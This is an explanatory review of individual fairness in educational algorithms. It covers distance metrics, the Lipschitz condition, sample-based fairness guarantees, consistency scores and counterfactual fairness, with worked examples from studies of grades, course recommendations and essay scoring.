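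A college may have to act before its advisers agree on a distance. If half of them set w, the weight for paid work, at 0.2 and half set it at 1, the college could look for chances that satisfy both standards. Satisfying w = 0.2 requires a change of 0.14, and satisfying w = 1 requires 0.09. Satisfying both requires only 0.14, because the standard with w = 0.2 is at least as strict as the other for every pair.

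Meeting several standards at once requires larger changes to scores when each standard is strict about different pairs. In one of Shah's examples, five people have scores of 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1, and the scores of similar people may differ by at most 0.05. One possible standard treats the first and second people as similar, and the third and fourth, while the other pairs the second with the third and the fourth with the fifth. Either standard alone requires a change of 0.10, because the two people in each pair can move towards each other without affecting anyone else. Under both standards, all four neighbouring gaps must shrink to 0.05, so the scores can span only 0.20 in total. The people at the two ends must then each move by 0.40, four times as far as under either standard alone.

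Shah proves that with n people, meeting every standard at once can require up to n − 1 times as much change to the scores as the single standard that requires the most. If every limit is at least 0.05, this multiple cannot exceed 19, however many students the college has. Even 19 times a small change could flatten the whole schedule, so it is worth finding out which standard applies before changing any scores.

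Keeping an old standard while adopting a new one can require larger changes to decisions. Suppose four students have chances of 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, and the old standard lets neighbours differ by up to 0.33. The new one limits the gap to 0.17 for the first two students and for the last two. Changing each student's chance by 0.08 would bring both pairs within that limit, but it would widen the middle gap to 0.50 and break the old standard. Satisfying both standards requires changing some chances by 0.17, twice as much.

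### Guarantees that tolerate some unfair pairs

The linear program and Shah's repair need a limit for every pair they protect. A college that knows only some distances, or wants its policy to work for future students, has to accept a weaker guarantee.

Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, allow a small share of pairs to break the condition. Their rule for a policy h is

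P(|h(x) − h(y)| > d(x, y) + γ) ≤ α

where x and y are two people drawn at random, γ is a little extra slack and α is the share of pairs that may break the rule. They assume that the distance is fully known, but testing a policy takes few of its values. The college can divide 1,000 randomly chosen students into 500 separate pairs and check only those. If it finds no violations, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.6% of all pairs break the rule, provided that it fixed the policy before drawing the sample.

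Training a policy on the sample takes more students. Rothblum and Yona prove that a policy that is fair on a large enough sample will be nearly as fair in the population the sample came from. Halving the margin for error in either α or γ quadruples the number of students in their bound. Their guarantee does not cover perfect fairness, because a sample may miss a small group that the policy treats badly.

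Rothblum and Yona also show that requiring perfect fairness can make learning impossible in practice. They construct two distances that no efficient program can tell apart, under a standard assumption from cryptography. One puts everybody far apart, while the other gives each person a hidden counterpart at distance zero who has the opposite outcome, so a perfectly fair policy can do no better than guessing. Because an efficient program can't tell which distance it has been given, one that must be perfectly fair can do no better than guessing under either. Rothblum and Yona acknowledge that these distances are contrived, so the result does not rule out perfect fairness under a college's own distance.

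Their guarantee limits the share of pairs that violate the rule, but not which pairs. With α = 1%, the college could break the rule for 4,995 of the 499,500 pairs among 1,000 students, enough to treat five students unfairly compared with everyone else. The violations could also concentrate on close pairs. If preparedness follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, only about 7.5% of random pairs are within 2 points of each other, as Ana and Ben are. Violations in 1% of all pairs could therefore affect about 13% of these close pairs. A college could avoid this by testing close pairs separately.

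Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, do not assume that the distance is known. They ask a panel for the distances of a random sample of pairs and permit some noise in the answers. Their guarantee, metric multifairness, covers averages over many overlapping sets of pairs. For each set S,

average gap in S ≤ average distance in S + τ

where τ is a small slack. One set might contain every pair of a commuter and a residential student who both had good school grades. Kim and colleagues want many detailed sets because broad ones protect very little. If residential students are better prepared on average, a rule about commuters and residents as a whole would let a college favour unprepared residents over well-prepared commuters.

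The number of distances required grows with

log(number of sets / δ) / (smallest share of pairs in any set × τ²)

where δ is the accepted risk of failure. Going from a thousand sets to a million raises it by only about 70% at a 5% risk, so a college can protect many sets almost as cheaply as a few. The starting figure is high, however. For a thousand sets that each contain at least 5% of pairs, and a slack equivalent to 0.05 in students' chances, the formula gives about 20,000 distances, leaving aside constants that could raise the number.

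A set of pairs can also pass on average while containing an unfair pair. Suppose a set contains Ana and Ben, with a gap of 0.40 and a distance of 0.02, and three pairs like Ben and Cara, each with a gap of 0.10 and a distance of 0.30. The set passes because its average gap, 0.175, is below its average distance, 0.23. The guarantee is much stronger for a set that contains only similar pairs, since it has no large distances to offset an unfair gap.

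Kim and colleagues' method can also correct a finished model's predictions without access to its training data. This would suit the Ontario college, which cannot inspect its vendor's model.

### When similar treatment produces equal rates

A policy that treats similar individuals similarly may still give two groups very different rates of tutoring. Dwork and colleagues show that the size of the possible difference depends on the Earthmover distance between the groups. Imagine each group's scores as a pile of earth. The Earthmover distance is the smallest average distance that the earth has to travel to turn one pile into the other. If d is a true metric with no distance above 1, then

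largest possible difference in rates = Earthmover distance

Suppose multilingual students' scores have the same distribution as English-only students' scores, but shifted down 15 points. Moving every multilingual student up 15 points makes the groups match, so the Earthmover distance is 0.15, and under any compliant policy the groups' tutoring rates can differ by at most 15 percentage points. A policy that gives each student a tutor with probability 1 − score/100 reaches this limit, with multilingual students getting tutors 15 percentage points more often.

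Groups with equal average scores can still have different rates. If everyone in one group scores 60, and half of another group score 40 and half score 80, both groups average 60 but the Earthmover distance between them is 0.20. A policy that favours students far from 60, in either direction, could give the second group a rate 0.20 higher.

Statistical parity does not ensure that similar people are treated similarly. A college could offer tutoring to 30% of commuters and 30% of residents, yet choose the residents who need it most and the commuters who need it least. Dwork and colleagues warn that somebody might do this deliberately, picking unsuitable members of a group to argue later that helping the group is a waste.

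The Lipschitz condition and equal rates across groups are hardest to combine when the groups are far apart. Dwork and colleagues describe a small group whose members nearly all resemble one section of a larger group. To equalise the rates, the decision-maker has to treat the small group like the average member of the larger one. The Lipschitz condition then requires similar treatment for the section that resembles the small group, and the policy ends up treating nearly everyone alike.

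Their remedy keeps the Lipschitz condition within each group and relaxes it between groups. A program matches each multilingual student with a weighted mix of English-only students as close to them as possible. Similar multilingual students must get similar mixes, and together the mixes must cover the English-only group evenly. The college then runs the linear program on the English-only students, counting losses for both groups, and each multilingual student gets the average treatment of their mix. Both groups have the same rate, or nearly so if the program allows a small error. The average breach of the Lipschitz condition between groups is no larger than the average distance between multilingual students and their mixes.

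As a side effect, the remedy distinguishes less between strong and weak students in the multilingual group. Suppose English-only students' chances range from 0.20 to 0.80. If two of these students are 32 points apart, their chances may differ by up to 0.32. Two multilingual students who are 32 points apart must have mixes that overlap by at least 68%, so their chances can differ by at most 0.32 × 0.60, or about 0.19. Adding 15 points to every multilingual student's score before calculating distances would bring the Earthmover distance to zero without this side effect.

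Equal rates may be the wrong aim for tutoring, though. If the 15 points reflect a real difference in preparedness, equalising the rates takes tutoring away from the group that needs it more, whereas the same adjustment in admissions would help that group.

### Whether the two kinds of fairness conflict

Binns's point that a distance can correct for distorted scores is part of a broader argument in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*. Binns thinks individual and group fairness measures can each express either consistency or equality, though people usually link individual fairness with consistency and group fairness with equality.

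Binns also rejects the idea that only individual fairness treats people as individuals. Two students with identical records get identical scores even if they differ in other ways, so the method still generalises from the group of people with the same record. Treating someone entirely as an individual would mean judging their case on its own facts, including facts the model never received.

In Binns's admissions example, staff who attribute one group's lower test scores to disadvantage can either require equal admission rates or keep individual fairness with a distance corrected for that disadvantage. Under the Earthmover result, the second option also leads to equal rates if the correction removes the whole difference between the groups.

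This resolves the conflict when the college has one explanation for the whole gap, but some conflict remains when the explanation is mixed. If 10 of the 15 points come from badly worded quizzes and 5 reflect a real difference, the corrected distance still allows rates to differ by 0.05. A college that wanted exactly equal rates for another reason, such as public trust, would have to treat some equally prepared students differently. *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* argues that Dwork and colleagues' condition is also closely linked to a group rule called base rate tracking, which roughly requires differences between groups' average scores to match differences in how often the predicted outcome occurs.

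### Comparing policies that are not perfectly fair

Dwork and colleagues point out that an auditor can use a distance to certify a policy or detect unfairness, even if the distance uses information the model never had. For example, a college could let an auditor use students' reasons for having a job without including those reasons in its prediction model.

Most real policies will fail such an audit for some pairs, and the college then has to decide which failures are worst. Suppose one policy exceeds the limit for a single pair by 0.38, and another exceeds it for 1,000 pairs by 0.01 each. The first policy is worse if the college judges by the largest violation, but the second is worse if it judges by the number or total of violations. In *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) set out ways to compare unfair policies like these. They argue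 that a finite amount of evidence should be enough to show any failure of individual fairness. In the tutoring example, that evidence is the distance between Ana and Ben, together with their chances. An average difference between groups does not identify any person who could use it to appeal.

Ben-David and colleagues also want a measure of unfairness to have a direction, for instance by ranking the possible decisions from better to worse. If a tutor is a benefit, Ana is the one with a complaint. An auditor can then count the students who lose out in each group. If commuters are 30% of students but 75% of those treated worse than a similar student, the college has found a group problem in addition to the individual cases. Seeing Ben's record would invade his privacy, so an independent official might have to examine the comparison for Ana.

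### The flaws of nearest-neighbour scores

Many audits use a simpler measure called consistency. AIF360, a software toolkit for measuring fairness, calculates it as

consistency = 1 − average of |person's prediction − average prediction of their k nearest neighbours|

with k = 5 unless the user changes it. A score of 1 means that every prediction equals the average of its neighbours' predictions.

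*On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) cites Waller and colleagues' 2025 concerns that averaging can obscure unfairness to individuals and that the score is sensitive to the underlying distance. The score first averages over each student's neighbours. Suppose Ana has a chance of 0.50 and her five neighbours have 0.10, 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90. Their average is also 0.50, so the difference is zero, although two very similar students have chances 0.40 away from hers. The score then averages over all students. If 990 students match their neighbours perfectly and 10 differ by 0.80, the college scores 0.992.

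The distance determines who each student's neighbours are. *On the use of graph models* uses ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences. If a college applied this to raw records containing preparedness in points and family income in dollars, a difference of 1,000 dollars would outweigh any difference in preparedness, and the audit would compare students with others of similar income. The formula also finds five neighbours for every student, even one who is not similar to any other.

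Zhao and Ng address some of these problems. They describe Waller and colleagues' measure as reporting, for each person, how much a yes-or-no prediction differs from the neighbours' average. Zhao and Ng extend this to probabilities and other numerical predictions, including only people within a chosen radius and giving closer people more weight. Each student then has a score, and the college can review the cases of students with high scores. Zhao and Ng also use the scores as a penalty during training.

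With a radius of 0.05, Ana and Ben each score about 0.20 under the original tutoring schedule. Their chances differ by 0.40, but the average includes the student's own chance, so each is 0.20 from the average of 0.50. After the repair changes their chances to 0.49 and 0.51, their scores fall to 0.01. Zhao and Ng prove that if every pair within the radius satisfies the Lipschitz condition, nobody's score can exceed the radius times the condition's constant c. The reverse does not hold, because differences from several neighbours can cancel out in the average. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of fairness than a check of every close pair.

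Cara has nobody within 0.05, so her score is zero however the college treats her. Zhao and Ng recommend reporting how many students have at least one real neighbour and summarising the results for those students separately. A wider radius would include Cara but might compare her with students who are not similar to her.

Scores also depend on who else is in the data. If twenty students who resemble Ana transfer in and all get a chance of 0.30, her score falls close to zero, although her chance and Ben's have not changed. Zhao and Ng suggest using a fixed reference population when scoring one new person at a time. A college that audits its policy every year could keep the same reference population from year to year, so that a change in the scores reflects a change in the policy.

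## What education studies have used as the distance

Researchers have applied individual fairness to college grades, course recommendations and school essays. Some avoid choosing a distance by comparing each student with an imagined counterpart from another group. Others calculate a distance from whatever features their dataset contains.

### Comparing a student with an imagined counterpart

Hu and Rangwala (2020), in *Towards Fair Educational Data Mining*, predicted which students at George Mason University in Virginia would earn less than a B in a particular course. They used ten years of records on about 14,800 students in five majors and built a separate model for each of 61 courses, based only on grades in earlier courses. They think the need for a metric specific to each problem has held back Dwork and colleagues' rule. Their own rule requires that a student's predicted risk stay almost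 the same if the student's gender, or race, were different:

D(P(at risk | x, s), P(at risk | x, s′)) < ε

Here x is the student's earlier grades, s is the student's group, s′ is the other group and ε is a small number.

To apply the rule to gender, they train two neural networks for each course, one on men and one on women, and run every student's grades through both. If the women's network gives Ana a 40% risk and the men's network gives her 25%, training pushes the women's network towards 25%. Training also penalises the women's network for wrong predictions.

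With an ordinary logistic regression, the share of students flagged as at risk differed between men and women by 7.3 percentage points on average across the five majors. The paired networks cut this gap to 0.9 points, while average accuracy fell from 72.7% to 69.3%. Accuracy fell most in biology, from 76.6% to 67.7%.

These figures show an improvement in the gap between groups, which is a matter of group fairness. The networks could not have followed the rule better than the logistic regression, which met it exactly. The regression never received gender as an input, so it gave the male and female versions of each student the same risk. *Algorithmic unfairness mitigation in student models* gives a reason for caution about improvements in group fairness. The methods it tested made student models 22% fairer on average, but the models overgeneralised about groups, so help might not reach the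 students it was meant for.

The direction of the bias also varied, with women more likely to be at risk in some courses and men in others. Biased records did not always lead to biased predictions. Deho, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *How do the Existing Fairness Metrics and Unfairness Mitigation Algorithms contribute to …*, found the same when they compared bias-reduction methods on three years of dropout records from an Australian university. They also found that making a model fairer sometimes improved its performance.

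Like fairness through unawareness, the rule protects only exact matches, so it never compares Ana with another woman whose grades are almost the same.

### Replacing the distance with a causal model

Hu and Rangwala's rule changes Ana's gender but keeps her earlier grades fixed. Counterfactual fairness, which Kim and Kim applied to education data, instead uses the grades she would have had if she had been a man. Working out those grades requires a causal model, which consists of a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and an equation for each effect.

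Suppose that in a college's causal model, women study two hours more a week than men because of their gender, and each extra hour adds 2 points to the preparedness score. Ana scores 62, so she would have scored 58 as a man. Hu and Rangwala's rule requires the college to treat her like a man who scored 62, but counterfactual fairness requires it to treat her like a man who scored 58. The causal model replaces the distance because it determines which man counts as Ana's equal.

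Kim and Kim used records of 20,798 American law students, records from the Open University in Britain, and grades in mathematics (395 students) and Portuguese (649 students) from two Portuguese secondary schools. They took the causal diagram for the law school data from earlier research and produced the other diagrams with a program that estimates causes from patterns in the data. They did not ask educators to draw the diagrams, but they plan to use expert knowledge in later work.

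Outside the law school data, they applied the simplest version of the rule, which drops every feature that the protected attribute influences, directly or indirectly. For the mathematics grades, they dropped study time, absences, alcohol consumption and both earlier grades from the same year. The gap between girls' and boys' predictions, which had stayed at 0.74 when they deleted only gender, fell to 0.12. But the typical error of a linear regression rose from 2.0 to 4.2 points on a 20-point scale.

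This is a large loss, and it is awkward for Kizilcec and Lee's proposal. They hope to build a metric from repeated assessments like the two earlier grades, but the rule discards those grades because gender affects study time and study time affects grades. A fuller version of the rule would keep the part of each grade that gender doesn't explain, though it requires stronger assumptions about causes nobody has measured.

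The diagrams are also open to dispute. The program treated help from a student's family as an effect of gender in the mathematics data, but not in the Portuguese data from the same two schools. The small samples may explain this better than any real difference between mathematics and Portuguese. On the Open University records, the program drew an arrow from gender to age, and the arrow disappeared only because Kim and Kim ignored weak links. The program is designed for continuous measurements, but gender is categorical.

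Even with a correct diagram, people could disagree on moral grounds about which effects to remove. If women study more, an adviser might think the extra hours deserve credit as effort, and so refuse to remove the effect of those hours. The disagreement over Ben's paid work is of the same kind.

### Changing only a student's stated background

Researchers can carry out the imagined comparison directly with a language model by submitting the same essay twice and changing only the description of the student. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) asked four language models for feedback on 600 essays by American eighth-graders, and varied what they told the models about the writer's race, gender, learning needs and motivation. When the description mentioned race, language or disability, the feedback on the same essay often contained more praise and less substantive criticism.

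*LLMs are Biased Teachers* (Weissburg, Anand and colleagues, 2024) tested how nine models chose and wrote explanations for students from different backgrounds. On average, the explanations differed most by income and least by race and sex. Much stronger models have appeared since both experiments, so the size of these differences may have changed.

In these tests the two essays are at distance zero, so nobody has to judge how similar they are. But somebody still has to decide that the student's background should not count. This is easy to accept for a grade but less clear for feedback, since a teacher might want the model to explain English articles to a student who is still learning the language. Giving a student more praise and less criticism because of their background is harder to defend, because it withholds help the student could use.

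A college running such a test should repeat each request many times, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose a model passes Farah's essay in 60% of runs when the prompt calls her a native speaker and in 50% when it calls her multilingual. With 100 runs per prompt, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points, so the 10-point gap could be due to chance. With 1,000 runs per prompt, the margin falls to about 4 points.

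The test can also miss bias. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4o could often infer a writer's gender and first language from the essay itself. If the model infers that Farah is multilingual and marks her down for it, changing the label may make no difference to her grade.

### Distances taken from the dataset

Hu and Rangwala could not avoid a distance altogether. They also reported consistency scores, which have the weaknesses of any nearest-neighbour average. To find each student's neighbours, Hu and Rangwala used Gower similarity, which for grades is

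similarity = average over courses of (1 − |difference in grade| / range of grades)

They gave every earlier course the same weight. Suppose a college wants to predict results in a second programming course from grades in introductory programming and chemistry, on a scale from 0 to 4:

| | Programming | Chemistry | Distance from Ana, equal weights | Distance from Ana, programming counted three times |
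|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 3 | | |
| Ben | 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Cara | 2 | 3 | 0.125 | 0.19 |

With equal weights, Cara is Ana's nearest neighbour. Ben is nearest if programming counts three times as much, and most programming lecturers would probably find that weighting more sensible. Lecturers already make rough judgements about how much each course matters when they set prerequisites, so a department could start from the prerequisites when choosing weights.

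Some methods reduce bias by altering the training data, so the records may also change before anyone calculates a distance. *Measuring Feature-Level Changes in Preprocessing Unfairness Mitigation* tested several such methods on four education datasets and found that some alter the data much more than others. A college that looked for Ana's neighbours in the altered data might find different students, so it should keep the original records for the audit.

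Marras, Boratto and colleagues (2021), in *Equality of Learning Opportunity via Individual Fairness in Personalized Recommendations*, point out a more serious problem with distances based on past records. They studied course recommendations for 43,021 learners on an online platform, using 529,857 ratings of 24,321 courses. They scored each list of ten recommended courses on seven aims taken mainly from writing on curriculum design, such as whether the courses were up to date, affordable and well rated. They use "consistency" to mean how well a list matches these aims overall, which is unrelated to the nearest-neighbour score of the same name.

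Suppose Ben and Eli have both taken mostly outdated and expensive courses. A distance based on past courses makes them similar, so a recommender that keeps offering both of them poor courses treats similar learners similarly. Marras and colleagues found this pattern with most of the ten recommendation methods they tried. Learners with similar histories got recommendations of similar quality, and those whose earlier courses had matched the aims well kept getting better lists. These recommenders roughly satisfied the usual idea of individual fairness but continued the inequality.

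Marras and colleagues therefore dropped similarity from their rule and required that everyone's list of recommended courses match the aims equally well. Before correction, the average match ranged from 0.52 for a recommender that simply suggested popular courses to 0.72 for the best method, where 1 is a perfect match. They then reordered the recommendations to improve the match, which cut the average price of one learner's ten courses by about 60%.

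The new rule still depends on someone's choice of aims. In their tests, Marras and colleagues set every aim to its maximum for every learner, including familiarity, which means offering courses in subjects the learner has already studied. That would be a poor fit for a learner who wants to try a new field. They acknowledge this and say they have not tested the approach with live learners.

### How another distance changes the verdict on an essay scorer

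Doewes, Saxena and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Fairness Evaluation for Automated Essay Scoring System*, compared essays instead of students. They used 1,569 stories about patience by seventh-graders, averaging 187 words, and trained programs to predict the marks human markers had given. They then checked all 1,230,096 pairs of essays against the Lipschitz condition, which here means that two essays' scores may differ by no more than the distance between the essays.

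To calculate a distance, they turned each essay into a list of numbers and measured the angle between two lists (cosine distance). They tried four ways of making the list. Two count words and short phrases, and one of those gives less weight to common terms. The other two, Sentence-BERT and LASER, use neural networks trained to represent meaning. The table shows the results for one type of scoring program, gradient boosting. Agreement with markers is measured by a form of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. The two human markers' agreement with each other was 0.72.

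| How essays become numbers | Agreement with markers | Pairs that meet the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.71 | 99.0% |
| Word counts, common terms weighted down | 0.70 | 99.9% |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.72 | 94.7% |
| LASER | 0.77 | 53.9% |

The program that agreed best with the human markers looks by far the least fair. Doewes and colleagues warn against comparing the rows, because the four methods spread their distances very differently. LASER puts many essays close together, so even modest differences in score break the condition, while word counts put most essays far apart, so nearly any difference in score is allowed. The scoring program also changes from row to row, since it uses the same numbers as the distance. But the four programs agreed with the markers about equally well, so the distance probably explains most of the fall from 99.9% to 53.9%.

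A high pass rate can therefore mean very little. Another program, a ridge regression on word counts, met the condition for 99.2% of pairs, but its scores for similar essays were no closer together than those for very different ones. Doewes and colleagues recommend gradient boosting with Sentence-BERT because it did reasonably well on all their checks.

Scaling also makes the fairness of two essays' scores depend on the other essays in the collection. Doewes and colleagues rescaled the values so that distances and scores both run from 0 to 1, which puts the two most dissimilar essays 1 apart. Suppose two essays have a cosine distance of 0.12, and distances in the collection range from close to 0 up to 0.40. After rescaling, the two essays are 0.30 apart, so a gap of 0.20 in their scores is allowed. If another student submits an essay on the wrong topic and the largest distance rises to 0.80,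 the same two essays are only 0.15 apart and the same gap is unfair.

The researchers could also have used the difference between human marks as the distance. Suppose one student writes about waiting for a doctor and another about teaching a brother to fish, and the markers give both stories the same marks on every criterion, but the program scores them 0.70 and 0.50. The gap would be acceptable under a distance based on word counts, because the stories share few words, but unfair under one based on human marks, because the distance between them is zero. I think the distance based on human marks is better for judging a grading program, because students' marks should not depend on which story they chose to tell.

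However, the program learns from the same marks, so the fairness check becomes largely a check of accuracy. Any bias the markers share would also enter the distance.

### No distance from teachers or repeated tests

Kim and Kim name four earlier studies of individual fairness in education, by Hu and Rangwala, by Marras, by Doewes and by Deho. The table compares the first three with Kim and Kim's own study.

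| Study | Who chose the comparison | Repeated assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and Rangwala | The researchers | Grades in earlier courses, all weighted equally |
| Marras and colleagues | The researchers, drawing on curriculum design | None |
| Doewes and colleagues | The researchers | None, only one writing task |
| Kim and Kim | A program, or earlier research | Two earlier grades in the Portuguese school data, which they dropped |

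None of the four studies built its distance by asking teachers or advisers how alike two students or two essays were. Doewes and colleagues say that people cannot judge more than a million pairs, but teachers could have answered triplet questions about a few hundred essays. The study instead checked its distances against twelve interpretable features, such as length and spelling errors. It also had a program paraphrase the essays, and found that all four methods ranked the paraphrases by similarity in the same order as the originals. This shows that the distances withstand some changes of wording, but not that a teacher would agree with them.

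Hu and Rangwala came closest to what Kizilcec and Lee have in mind, since they had many grades for each student, but they did not combine the grades into a measure of preparedness or estimate its reliability. Online platforms are less promising for this because, according to Marras and colleagues, they often do not record quiz and exam results. Marras and colleagues therefore had to measure whether courses suited a learner's ability by the mix of difficulty levels on offer.

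### Why essays are an easier case than applicants

Several of the hardest choices in defining a distance don't arise when essays are marked to a shared rubric. Doewes and colleagues used essays that were all stories written for the same task. Two markers scored each one for ideas, organisation, style and conventions, and their scores add up to a mark from 0 to 6 on each criterion. A simple distance between two essays is the sum of the differences between their marks on the four criteria, divided by the maximum of 24. An essay with marks of 5, 4, 4 and 3 is then about 0.04 from one with 4, 4, 4 and 3.

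Even here, the right distance depends on the purpose. An essay with marks of 6, 2, 4 and 4 has the same total as one with 2, 6, 4 and 4, but they are 0.33 apart by this distance. The school should treat them as equal when giving a final grade based on the total, but as far apart when choosing between a lesson on ideas and one on organisation. Teachers can probably agree on this, because the rubric already separates the qualities and the decision determines which ones matter.

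An admissions office has no rubric that everyone accepts. Applicants have taken different courses at different schools, and much of the evidence about them comes from other people. The experts in the Harvard case disagreed about whether one important rating measured character or bias. A college also has a limited number of places, so it can raise one applicant's chance of admission only by lowering someone else's, whereas a marker can raise one essay's score without lowering another's.

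Comparing only the essays also ignores differences between the students who wrote them. Doewes and colleagues imagine two students who write very similar essays, one of whom has a disability and needed much more time and effort. They argue that it would be unfair to consider only the essays. If the mark is meant to measure the quality of the writing, extra time seems a better remedy than a higher mark. But an admissions officer using the same essays to judge potential could reasonably conclude that the extra effort should count.
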